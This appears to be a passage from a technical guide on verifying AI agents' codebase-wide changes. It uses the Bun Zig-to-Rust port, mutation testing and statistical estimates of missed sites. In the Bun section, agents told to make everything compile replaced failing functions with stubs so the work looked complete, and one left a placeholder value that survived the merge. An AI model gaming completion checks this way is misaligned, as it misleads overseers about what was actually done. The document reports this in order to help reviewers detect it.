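The list of intended differences should give each field's new value, not just its name. If the comparison ignores the currency field because that field is supposed to change, it will miss a yen payment that the agent recorded in euros. The overseer should also check that every intended difference appears. If a yen payment through `debit` produces the same ledger entry as before, the agent has probably missed that alias.

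The method treats the old program's behavior as correct, so it won't detect an old bug that survives the change. It also depends heavily on the choice of inputs. Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, used it when porting an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. According to Anthropic, a small script ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions, and agents repaired the new one until all seven matched. Claude then wrote a broader set of tests and ran it on four successive nights, fixing what failed. These tests found small faults that the seven scenarios had missed.

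### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude agents to port it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The main account is Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Sumner has an interest in the result, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for the port.

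The old version had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and a long history of memory bugs, such as using memory after freeing it. Rust's compiler rejects many of these errors. The port added over a million lines in 11 days:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data must stay in memory.
2. Agents translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial, which exposed two serious problems in the rules.
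3. Up to 64 agents at a time translated the rest, without compiling anything.
4. Agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. Agents repaired failing tests. In two days, the number of failing test files in continuous integration fell from 972 to 23.
6. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after the whole suite had passed on every platform.

The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

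For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers did not see the writer's reasoning and had instructions to look for reasons the code was wrong. In one case, the new code gave a library a data pipe to close later, but Rust would have freed the pipe's memory before the library finished with it. The code compiled, and a reviewer found the fault by reading it. Sumner checked that the reviewers were catching real differences. He also read a lot of the code next to the Zig original, but did not read all of it.

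When told to get every part to compile, the agents also replaced functions that had errors with stubs, placeholders that do no real work. This would have made the work look complete when it wasn't. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Anthropic's guide advises teams to count a file as translated once the new file exists. This makes interrupted work easy to resume, but a file full of stubs would also count as translated.

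### Why one suite could judge both versions

Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, which Bun itself runs, so the same tests worked on both versions. Willison (2026) describes this as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any implementation can run. Bun published these totals for the port and reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test:

| Platform | Test files | Tests | Individual checks |
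|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 13 x64 | 4,174 | 60,624 | 1,386,826 |
| macOS 14 arm64 | 4,175 | 58,850 | 1,259,953 |
| Windows 2019 x64 | 4,173 | 57,337 | 1,007,544 |

The Windows run included 27% fewer checks than the Debian run, even though the number of files was almost the same. Counting files would therefore be a poor way to confirm that everything ran. It is better to compare the old and new versions on the same platform.

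That comparison is especially important here because Bun's test runner was part of the port. If the new runner had silently skipped tests or ignored failed checks, the suite could have passed even if the ported code was broken. Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running. An overseer could also add a test that must fail, or run the tests with a separate runner.

A failing test didn't always mean the Rust port of Bun was wrong. One test gave Bun a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error. The port used less memory for each level, so it read the file without an error and failed the test. Some users also wanted the port to behave differently from the old version. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, had found memory leaks in the old version and database connections that did not recover after a pause. It tested the port for both problems and found neither.

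### The nineteen regressions

By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the team knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Bun explains four of them:

| Fault | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| A necessary step sat inside a check that Rust removes from release builds | Reloading certain web pages in a release build |
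| The Zig code ignored a leftover byte, but the Rust code crashed | Certain text with an odd number of bytes |
| An agent left a temporary value of 64 where the old code used 2,048 | A project with more than 270,272 long filenames |
| The code that adds colours to text also altered the text itself | Printing a package name as a link |

The first fault shows why the overseer should test the same kind of build that users will receive. Debug builds worked, so testing only those would have missed it.

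The temporary value is the clearest case of unfinished work. A comment in the code described it as a stand-in until a later phase, but it was still there after the merge. It also exposed an older bug, which the agents had copied from the Zig code and which the higher limit had prevented from occurring. All 60,000 tests passed, but a search of the finished code for words such as "stand-in", "placeholder" and "TODO" would have found the comment.

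### The dispute about the suite

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, doubts that the tests justified the merge. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he points out that the same suite had missed the many bugs Sumner complained about in the Zig version, and asks why it should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed code.

Sumner's post, published a day earlier, contains a partial answer. The test suite was one of several checks, along with the reviewing agents and the Rust compiler. Sumner also treated merging and releasing as separate decisions. After the merge, the team completed 11 rounds of automated security review and began continuously fuzzing Bun's parsers (running them on huge numbers of generated inputs). The fuzzing led to about 15 proposed fixes.

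Kelley is right that the suite could not find every bug, as the 19 regressions confirm. But "unreviewed" is accurate only if it means that no person had read all of the code. The suite's weakness at finding rare memory errors also doesn't mean that it was bad at detecting changes in ordinary behaviour, which was its main purpose during the port. Rust's compiler now prevents those memory errors in most of the code, though it can't rule out all of them in blocks marked `unsafe`, which contain about 4% of the Rust code.

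Sumner and Kelley also disagree about earlier testing. Sumner wrote that the team already fuzzed Bun's runtime functions continuously, while Kelley recalls the team saying on calls that it fuzzed nothing. Sumner replied that the team had added a fuzzer in November 2025, so each statement may have been true at a different time.

### What the number does and doesn't imply

A very large test suite passed despite nineteen regressions, so passing it did not establish that the two versions behaved the same. The benchmark by Hong and colleagues also supports this conclusion.

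Hundreds of test files failed before the agents repaired the code, so the suite probably exposed far more faults than it missed. The number of regressions therefore doesn't show that the suite was weak. The count includes only faults that somebody had noticed and traced to the port, so one regression per 53,000 added lines is not the port's error rate. Users had also had limited time to find faults, because Claude Code had run on the port only since 17 June and the first stable release, Bun 1.4, was still to come.

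Other teams probably wouldn't get the same result with a smaller test suite. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that repeating Bun's rewrite requires an extremely robust suite and an engineer who knows the code very well.

The September release notes, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026), label 15 of the fixed bugs as regressions in version 1.4.0. One made some web requests time out too early, and another lost the end of a download. It's unclear how many of these regressions the port caused, because version 1.4 also included fixes for more than 2,900 issues and many new features, and any of those changes could have introduced the faults.

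To find out whether the port caused each fault, the team could run an example of the fault on the last version before the port and the first version after it. If the example works on the earlier version and fails on the later one, the port caused the fault. An overseer should therefore keep both versions runnable and merge a codebase-wide change separately from other work.

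## Testing whether the tests would notice a missed place

The overseer can use mutation testing to find out whether a missed site would make a test fail. Mutation testing inserts faults into the code and measures the quality of the tests by the share of these faults that make a test fail. In a codebase-wide change, the most useful fault to insert is the old code, restored at one site.

### How mutation testing works

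Suppose the payment program contains the code below. Its only test starts with a total of 0, adds a fee of 25 and expects 25.

```java
if (fee > 0) {
    total = total + fee;
}
```

Mutation testing has five steps:

1. Make mutants, each with one small edit.
2. Compile each mutant and discard any that fail to compile.
3. Run the tests on the original program and on each mutant. A test that already fails on the original can't count as killing a mutant.
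4. Calculate the share of mutants that the tests killed.
5. Read the surviving mutants and write a test for each one that reveals a gap.

| Mutant | Result with a total of 0 and a fee of 25 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `fee < 0` | 0 | Killed |
| `total - fee` | -25 | Killed |
| Addition deleted | 0 | Killed |
| `total = fee` | 25 | Survives |
| `fee >= 0` | 25 | Equivalent |

The last mutant differs from the original only when the fee is 0, and adding 0 changes nothing. No test can kill it, so it shouldn't count against the tests:

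*mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants) = 3 / (5 − 1) = 75%*

The surviving mutant, `total = fee`, passes because the test starts from 0, where adding the fee and replacing the total with it give the same result. A second test that starts from 100 would kill this mutant and raise the score to 100%.

Line coverage was 100% from the start, so it didn't reveal the problem. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports the same pattern on a larger scale. Most of the suites that language models wrote had close to 100% coverage, but mutation scores varied widely, and the correlation between coverage and mutation score was only 0.11. Suites with more tests tended to have slightly lower scores.

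### Equivalent mutants and running costs

Equivalent mutants make up between 4% and 39% of all mutants in real software, according to figures cited in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026). No algorithm can identify all of them, because whether two programs always behave alike is undecidable. Some researchers therefore leave them in the total. In *Test vs Mutant*, Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026) divide by all the mutants that compile, which would give 60% in the example above. If 39% of the mutants were equivalent, a perfect suite would score only 61% by that method.

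The other difficulty is computing time, since each mutant needs its own test run. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) explains that mutating all of Google's roughly two billion lines of code would be infeasible. Google's system mutates only lines that a developer has just changed and that at least one test runs, with at most one mutant per line. Developers at first judged only 15% of the reported mutants useful. One of the useless ones changed a list's initial capacity from 64 to 16, a change nobody should write a test for. Filtering rules based on developers' feedback raised the useful share to 89%.

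### Whether mutation scores predict real faults

*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) reports a separate study of whether mutants would have pointed developers to the tests missing for 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google. For 1,043 of the bugs (about 70%), at least one mutant survived the tests that existed before the fix but was caught by the tests added with it. A developer who had seen that mutant and written a test for it might have prevented the bug.

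The other 30% of the bugs matter more for codebase-wide changes. Petrović and colleagues read 50 of them and found 23 for which no obvious kind of mutant exists, including subtle changes to configuration. Another 13 would have needed kinds of mutant that Google's system doesn't make, often ones that swap one name for another. Configuration entries and outdated names are typical of what an agent misses, so tests could get a good mutation score and still be weak there.

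Evidence that mutation scores predict how well tests detect real faults is mixed. Papadakis and colleagues studied tests written mostly by people and found little relation between the two among suites of equal size. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated the work with 101,123 tests that 11 language models had written for Java methods. Models whose tests had higher average mutation scores also detected more real bugs (a correlation of 0.86), but the correlation was weak among suites from the same model. An overseer usually has one suite to judge, so a general mutation score is of limited use in deciding whether to accept a change.

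### Restoring the old code at one site

The overseer can avoid much of this uncertainty by inserting the fault that matters. A missed site contains old code, so restoring the old code at a site the agent did alter creates the program that the overseer would have received if the agent had missed it. For the payment program, the steps are:

1. Make a scratch copy of the finished program. Put the old `charge(amount)` back in the interface and every class that implements it, with its original behaviour, and confirm that all the tests pass.
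2. At one altered site, restore the old code. For example, change `charge(amount, customer.currency())` back to `charge(amount)` at line 41 of `Checkout.java`. For generated code, restore the template and run the generator.
3. Build the program. If the build fails, repair the reversal or set it aside, because the compiler caught it and not the tests.
4. Run the tests that reach the site and record any that fail.
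5. Put the new code back and move to the next site.

The old method has to be available because the reversed call wouldn't compile without it. It also has to work normally. If it threw an error, every test that reached the site would fail, and the overseer would learn only which sites the tests run. Reflective calls and configuration entries are worth testing again with the old method deleted, if the team will release the program without it. A missed reflective call would then throw an error, and even a test that only ran it would fail.

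Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) use nearly the same procedure in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* to find edits that a patch didn't need. They undo each block of the finished patch separately and rerun the tests. Using the procedure to check completeness is a direct application of mutation testing, with the old code as the fault.

Their results for developers' own patches are a warning about relying on tests. The benchmark's tests for those fixes did not detect the reversal of 434 of 1,317 blocks of code (33%). A language model then wrote scripts that called the affected code in 432 of these cases, and the program behaved differently in 363 of them (84%). Goel and colleagues count a block as needed if reversing it leaves code that can't be parsed. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it would make a suite look better at detecting missed places than it is.

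Reversal also reduces doubt about whether artificial faults resemble real ones. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), a study at Facebook, cites research in which "wild-caught" mutants, which copy edits that developers made, represented some faults that standard mutants could not. Suite size is also less of a concern because, as *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) points out, it can't explain a difference between two runs of the same tests.

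The method fails when the change is supposed to preserve behaviour, as in the move from Joda-Time to `java.time`, because nearly every reversal is then an equivalent mutant. The overseer has to search for the old code instead. The payment program has a milder version of this problem at sites that always charge in the old default currency.

Reversing one site at a time can also make the tests look stronger than they are when sites depend on each other. Suppose a payment and its refund both used the old method. Reversing only the refund creates a mismatch that a test may catch, but if the agent missed both, the amounts would still agree and the test would pass. So the overseer should also reverse closely related sites together.

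### The payment program's results

Suppose the overseer reverses all 370 edits from the agent's first delivery, with these results:

| Kind of site | Reversed | A test failed | No test failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | 346 | 245 | 101 |
| Calls through an interface | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| Reflective calls | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Configuration or template entries | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **370** | **259** | **111** |

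The tests caught 259 of the 370 reversals, or 70%. If the agent had missed any one of the other 111 sites, the suite would still have passed. According to the earlier coverage figures, at most 56 of these are sites that no test runs. At the other 55 or more, a test ran the old code and still passed, so a coverage report would not have revealed the gap.

If the relevant tests take three minutes on average, the whole exercise takes about 18 hours on one machine or an hour on 20. The overseer can skip sites that no test executes, because reversing them can't make a test fail.

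The 70% may not apply to the 14 sites that static analysis did not find. If each missed site independently has a chance *d* of making a test fail, the probability that the suite passes with *m* missed sites is (1 − *d*)^*m*. The table shows how much this probability depends on *d* for 14 sites.

| Chance that the tests catch each missed site | Chance that the suite passes with all 14 missing |
|---|---|
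| 70% | About 5 in 100 million |
| 50% | About 6 in 100,000 |
| 20% | 4% |
| 5% | 49% |

If the tests had a 70% chance of catching each missed site, a pass would practically rule out 14 missed sites, but the suite would still pass 30% of the time with one missed. If the chance were 5%, the suite would pass about half the time even with all 14 missed, so a pass would be very weak evidence that the change is complete.

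The independence assumption is also doubtful. When Petrović and colleagues made several mutants of the same line, the tests usually killed either most of them or hardly any. Sites that share a module or a settings file may also tend to be caught or missed together. Suppose the tests would catch either all eight hidden reflective calls or none of them, and likewise for the six configuration entries. Even if the tests had a 70% chance of catching each group, the suite would pass 9% of the time.

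### Why missed sites are often the poorly tested ones

The 70% comes almost entirely from ordinary calls. Only four of the 370 reversals involved the kinds of site that are still hidden, and the tests caught one of those four. Four cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they are more relevant than the other 366.

The rate is likely to be low because an agent normally runs the tests and repairs what fails. If it misses ten sites and the tests expose seven, it will probably fix those seven, leaving three that the tests can't detect. Running the same tests again provides no new evidence about those three.

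The features that make a site hard to find by searching can also keep it out of the tests. The yearly refund job, for example, runs so rarely that developers may never have written a test for it. An agent is also unlikely to write a test for a site it doesn't know about. Goel and colleagues found that 67% of the test edits they could trace to a step in the agent's work referred to code that the agent's fix needed, so the agent's tests mostly followed its own edits.

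A new test can even pass because a place was missed. Zhao and colleagues showed a model a faulty version of a Java method that should treat two text objects with the same contents as equal, and the model wrote a test that required the wrong answer. Similarly, an agent asked to write tests for the refund job might read the unchanged code and write a test that expects yen refunds in euros, which would pass until somebody repaired the job.

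### How strong tests are in practice

Recent benchmarks suggest that even carefully prepared suites have large gaps. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 large features from projects such as Kubernetes and OpenJDK, each with a written proposal and the developers' solution. To check the tests, Peng and colleagues had language models write faulty versions of those solutions. Some left out a required capability, and others called the old implementation or used a wrong value. Peng and colleagues discarded every version that failed the existing regression tests, which left 1,688.

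The original tests of the new features detected 1,031 of the 1,688 faults (61.08%) and missed the other 657. Peng and colleagues then used coding agents to write tests for the missed faults and for code that the tests didn't reach. With 754 added tests, the suite detected 1,620 (95.97%). The increase shows that missed faults are a good guide for writing tests, but the higher figure probably overstates how well the suite would detect new faults, since most of the added tests targeted these ones.

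On Lolbench, too, agents failed most often because they changed some of the necessary files and modules but missed others. The best agents solved only 14% of the tasks. In nearly all the configurations tested, agents edited between 37% and 65% of the existing files that the developers had changed, although a valid solution need not change exactly the same files.

Tests that agents write for their own work are useful but incomplete. Goel and colleagues inserted 1,962 mutants into code that agents had changed in 271 bug-fixing tasks and compared three sets of tests:

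| Tests | Mutants killed |
|---|---|
| Existing tests in the files that the agent edited | 45.6% |
| Tests that the agent added or changed | 68.1% |
| The benchmark's own tests | 77.1% |

The agents' tests caught 102 mutants that the benchmark's tests missed, so an overseer has good reason to keep the agents' tests. But the logs recorded a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards for only 8.7% of the patches with test edits. Without that record, an overseer can't tell whether a test detects the original problem. The overseer can find out by undoing the fix and running the test.

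Agents do worse when they have to write a whole test suite from a description. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line programs without the code. The programs had an average of 74 mutants each, and each mutant broke one requirement. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average mutation score of 55.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 50.1%. About 95% of these two agents' tests passed on the correct program, so most were valid, but they missed many faults.

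One specification required a search command to accept several files, and the mutant ignored the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file, so it missed the fault. Another mutant produced a setup script for the wrong command shell. Claude Opus 5 requested the right script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, so the mutant survived. Combining the suites from Opus, Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised the share of mutants killed from 54% for Opus alone to 59%, so adding more agents is a weak remedy. Egashira and colleagues note that their mutants may not reflect the mix of faults in real software.

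### Using the survivors to improve the tests

The overseer can give the agent the 111 reversals that the suite missed and ask for tests that catch them, instead of just asking for more tests. Each new test should pass on the finished program and fail when somebody restores the old code at that site. Where the old and new code behave the same, the agent should explain why instead of writing a test that can't fail.

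These tests will protect the 111 known sites from later mistakes, but may do nothing for the 14 hidden ones. If the agent raises the score from 70% to 100% by writing one test per site, the overseer still can't assume that the suite would catch a site missing from the list. A more general check is more likely to catch one. For example, the test version of the ledger could reject any entry whose currency the calling code didn't supply. Any test that made a payment through an unaltered site would then fail, even if its author had never thought about currencies. To reach the hidden sites, the suite would still have to run every scheduled job and use every configuration entry, including `debit`.

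## Estimating how many places remain

After the searches, the build and the tests, the overseer has a list of known sites but doesn't know how many were missed. The overseer can estimate that number statistically, either by reading a random sample of the places that supposedly need no change, or by comparing the lists from two separate searches and working out from their overlap how many sites both missed.

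### Sampling the files that nobody changed

Suppose an agent left 20,000 files unchanged, but a share *p* of them should have changed. If a reviewer reads *n* of these files at random, the chance of finding none that should have changed is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so if the reviewer finds none, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. For a sample of 300 files, the bound is 1%, or about 200 of the 20,000 files.

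If only one file is bad, the chance of finding it equals the share of files read, so a 95% chance requires reading 19,000 of the 20,000 files. Lawyers face the same problem when they search large collections for documents relevant to a case. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) says a sample for estimating recall might need to contain about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of the collection is relevant, that means reading about 38,500 documents.

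The bound also holds only if the reader recognises every bad file they check. A reader who notices only half of them, and finds none in 300 files, can rule out only totals above 400 bad files.

Sampling by risk group makes better use of the reader's time. Suppose 500 of the 20,000 files use reflection or define aliases. The overseer reads 100 of these and finds seven bad ones, then reads 200 of the other 19,500 and finds none. Each result applies only to its own group:

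| Group | Files | Read | Bad | Conclusion for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection or aliases | 500 | 100 | 7 | About 35 bad files |
| All others | 19,500 | 200 | 0 | At most about 290 bad files (95% bound) |

Pooling the two samples would give seven bad files in 300, or about 470 in the whole codebase. That estimate is far too high because the overseer read a larger share of the risky files than of the others. The sensible next step is to read the remaining 400 risky files. That would find most of the expected omissions, but it wouldn't lower the upper bound for the 19,500 files outside the risky group.

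### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. The same calculation works for two searches of a codebase:

*estimated total = (sites on the first list × sites on the second list) / sites on both lists*

The agent changed 370 sites in its first delivery. After someone deleted the old method, the compiler listed 382 sites, of which the agent had changed 366, or 95.8%. If the agent found the same share of all sites, the total is 370 × 382 / 366, or about 386.

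The two lists together also contain 370 + 382 − 366 = 386 different sites, so nothing seems to remain. In fact 14 sites do. Repeating the calculation for each kind of site shows why:

| Kind of site | True sites | Agent | Compiler | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | 352 | 346 | 352 | 346 | 352 |
| Calls through an interface | 24 | 20 | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| Generated code | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | None |
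| Reflective calls | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Configuration or template entries | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | None |
| **Total** | **400** | **370** | **382** | **366** | **386** |

The formula allows one search to be better than the other, but it assumes that at least one of them is equally likely to find every site. Here both searches are much better at finding ordinary calls than reflective calls or aliases. The estimate of 386 is close to the number of sites the compiler can detect and gives almost no information about the others.

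Real searches differ in the same way. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, examined a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis while volunteers were removing unused parts of its code. In 1,000 of the proof's files, a simple text search found 97.3% of the uses the compiler had recorded within the same file, but only 16.1% of the uses of code from other files. They recommend a separate estimate for each type of use.

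False matches cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high, because they lengthen a list without adding to the overlap. About 18% of the text search's cross-file matches were false, which made the estimated total 22% too high. The 95% interval ran from 90,654 to 91,930 uses, but the true number was 74,660. A narrow interval therefore doesn't show that the assumptions hold, and false sites should be removed from both lists before the formula is used.

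### The 18 reflective and aliased sites

The agent found four of the payment program's 18 reflective calls and configuration entries, and the compiler found none. Because the two searches found no places in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate or upper limit.

The overseer needs a third search that can reach these sites. Logging every call to the old `charge` while the original program runs finds nine sites, including two that the agent had altered. The estimate is now 4 × 9 / 2 = 18 sites in total. Eleven are known (4 + 9 − 2), so about seven remain to be found.

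That happens to be correct, but the estimate depends heavily on the two shared sites. One match more or less would have changed it a great deal:

| Sites on both lists | Estimated total | Known | Estimated to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 12 | 24 |
| 2 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 2 |

Chapman's formula, a common correction for small samples, adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. It gives (5 × 10 / 3) − 1, or about 16 sites in total, with five still to be found. The usual approximate 95% interval is 7 to 24, but the total can't be below 11 because 11 sites are already known. An exact calculation gives 11 to about 127. The overseer can conclude that more sites probably remain, but not that the number remaining is seven.

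The estimate is also likely to be too low because the agent and the log tend to miss the same sites, such as those in rare jobs. Chang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Screening* that when searches are related in this way, the overlap gives only a minimum for the number missed. Here, only the agent found two of the sites, only the log found seven, and both found another two, so the minimum is 2 × 7 / 2 = 7. Chance variation in such small counts could still make this minimum wrong.

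In a larger example from Chang and Zhang, three AI reviewers select 200 of 1,000 items, and an expert accepts 120 of them. From these counts alone, the reviewers may have found anywhere from 13% to 100% of the acceptable items. The overlap between the reviewers lowers the upper limit to 44% if they tend to find the same items. To estimate the number missed without assumptions about the reviewers, the expert has to judge a random sample of the 800 rejected items. Judging 192 of them gives an estimate within 50 items of the true number, with 95% confidence.

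Adding a different kind of search can improve an estimate more than using a better formula. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used overlap to estimate how many actions were missing from an agent's logs. When the estimate relied on two logs that lost records in the same outages, its 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. The intervals were typically about four actions wide, but the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. After Theodoro added a record of the system's final state, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Another 23 planned runs were excluded because of technical faults.

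### Two language models are not two independent searches

The cheapest way to get another list is to ask a second model to repeat the search. This works for the overlap formula only if the models miss different sites. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both make an error:

*P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))*

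Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the models' error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model misses 20% of 400 sites. If their errors are independent, they both miss 4%, or 16 sites. With a correlation of 0.3, they both miss 8.8%, or about 35 sites. Their lists also overlap more, so the formula gives a total of 372, which would leave only seven sites to find.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. With one way of reading the models' internal states, the average error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for the same family. With another way of reading the internal states, it was higher for different families, at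 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Using more accurate models may not fix this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more alike. Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that they did so by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended maths and coding tasks.

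Coding experiments give similar results. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested 48 agent-written versions of a missile-interception program on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions used the wrong kind of circle in the same geometric test, even when different agents wrote them in different languages. Human programmers made correlated errors on the same specification in a 1986 experiment, so the problem isn't peculiar to language models.

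Code review is closer to searching for missed sites. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five models on 150 samples and found that they largely detected the same bugs. All five found something in 55 samples, and none found anything in 19. A second model mostly added false alarms.

A second model can still be useful. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that voting among programs achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs. The overseer should add any new sites a second model finds to the list, but shouldn't take agreement between the models as evidence that the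 list is complete.

A language model and a static tool are more likely to miss different things. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found all the SQL injection flaws that Snyk's own analyser had reported, but none of the insecure network connections. Snyk, which sells the analyser, used its findings as the reference list, so this comparison can't show what the analyser missed. An overlap estimate also requires that both searches can reach the same sites, which is why the agent's and compiler's results gave no estimate for the 18.

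### When to stop searching

Another search is worth running if it is likely to save more than it costs:

*expected new sites × (loss from a missed site − cost of repairing it) > cost of the search*

If the next search resembles the earlier ones, Chang and Zhang's limit on the expected number of new sites is the number of sites that exactly one search has found, divided by the number of searches. Among the payment program's 18 sites, the agent alone found two and the log alone revealed seven, so a similar third search should add at most 9 / 2 = 4.5. Suppose, as in the earlier example of an impact set, that a missed site causes ten hours of work and a repair takes half an hour. The search could then save at most about 43 hours, so it isn't worth running if it takes longer. The agent and the log are quite different searches, so this limit is only a rough guide.

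The limit doesn't cover a new kind of search, such as running every scheduled job and tracing every configuration entry by hand. If that takes 16 hours, it has to find about two sites to save more time than it takes. It is probably worth doing, since about seven sites are thought to remain. If a missed site could cause customers to be charged the wrong amount, ten hours is too low an estimate of the loss, and the overseer should search for longer.

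Each additional site usually takes more work to find than the one before. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes the same pattern in legal searches, where relevant documents become more widely spaced as the search continues. Lawyers can stop at an agreed target, such as 80% recall with 95% confidence. A claim of completeness requires 100% recall, so the overseer can use this rule to judge when further searching is no longer worth the effort, but not when the change is complete.

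The overseer should also apply the rule separately to each kind of site, because repeated text searches that find nothing new are no reason to stop looking for aliases.

### Releasing a change that may be incomplete

If the overseer can't rule out missed sites, a staged release limits the damage they can do. For the payment program, the team could:

1. Keep the old `charge` for now, but make it raise an alert and record the payment whenever something calls it.
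2. Send 1% of payments through the new version, and increase the share only while no alerts appear.
3. Run rare jobs deliberately with test accounts, including the yearly refund job.
4. Delete the old method only after every job and configuration entry in scope has run without an alert.

The sampling bound applies here too. If 3,000 randomly chosen payments cause no alert, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 payments of that kind still uses the old method. The result provides no evidence about jobs that haven't run.

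The team also needs a quick way to undo the change. In the Riemann hypothesis project, a volunteer deleted eight pieces of code that seemed unused. A text search had skipped names that followed a dot, so it missed uses of six of the pieces. The deletion broke five modules. Another change restored the six pieces three minutes after the deletion went in. The repair was easy because the deletion was small and separate from other work.

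Undoing a payment change takes more than restoring the code, because the program may already have charged customers in the wrong currency. The team should record which version handled each payment so that it can find and correct the affected ones. Before the release, it should also check that the old version can read ledger entries written by the new one.
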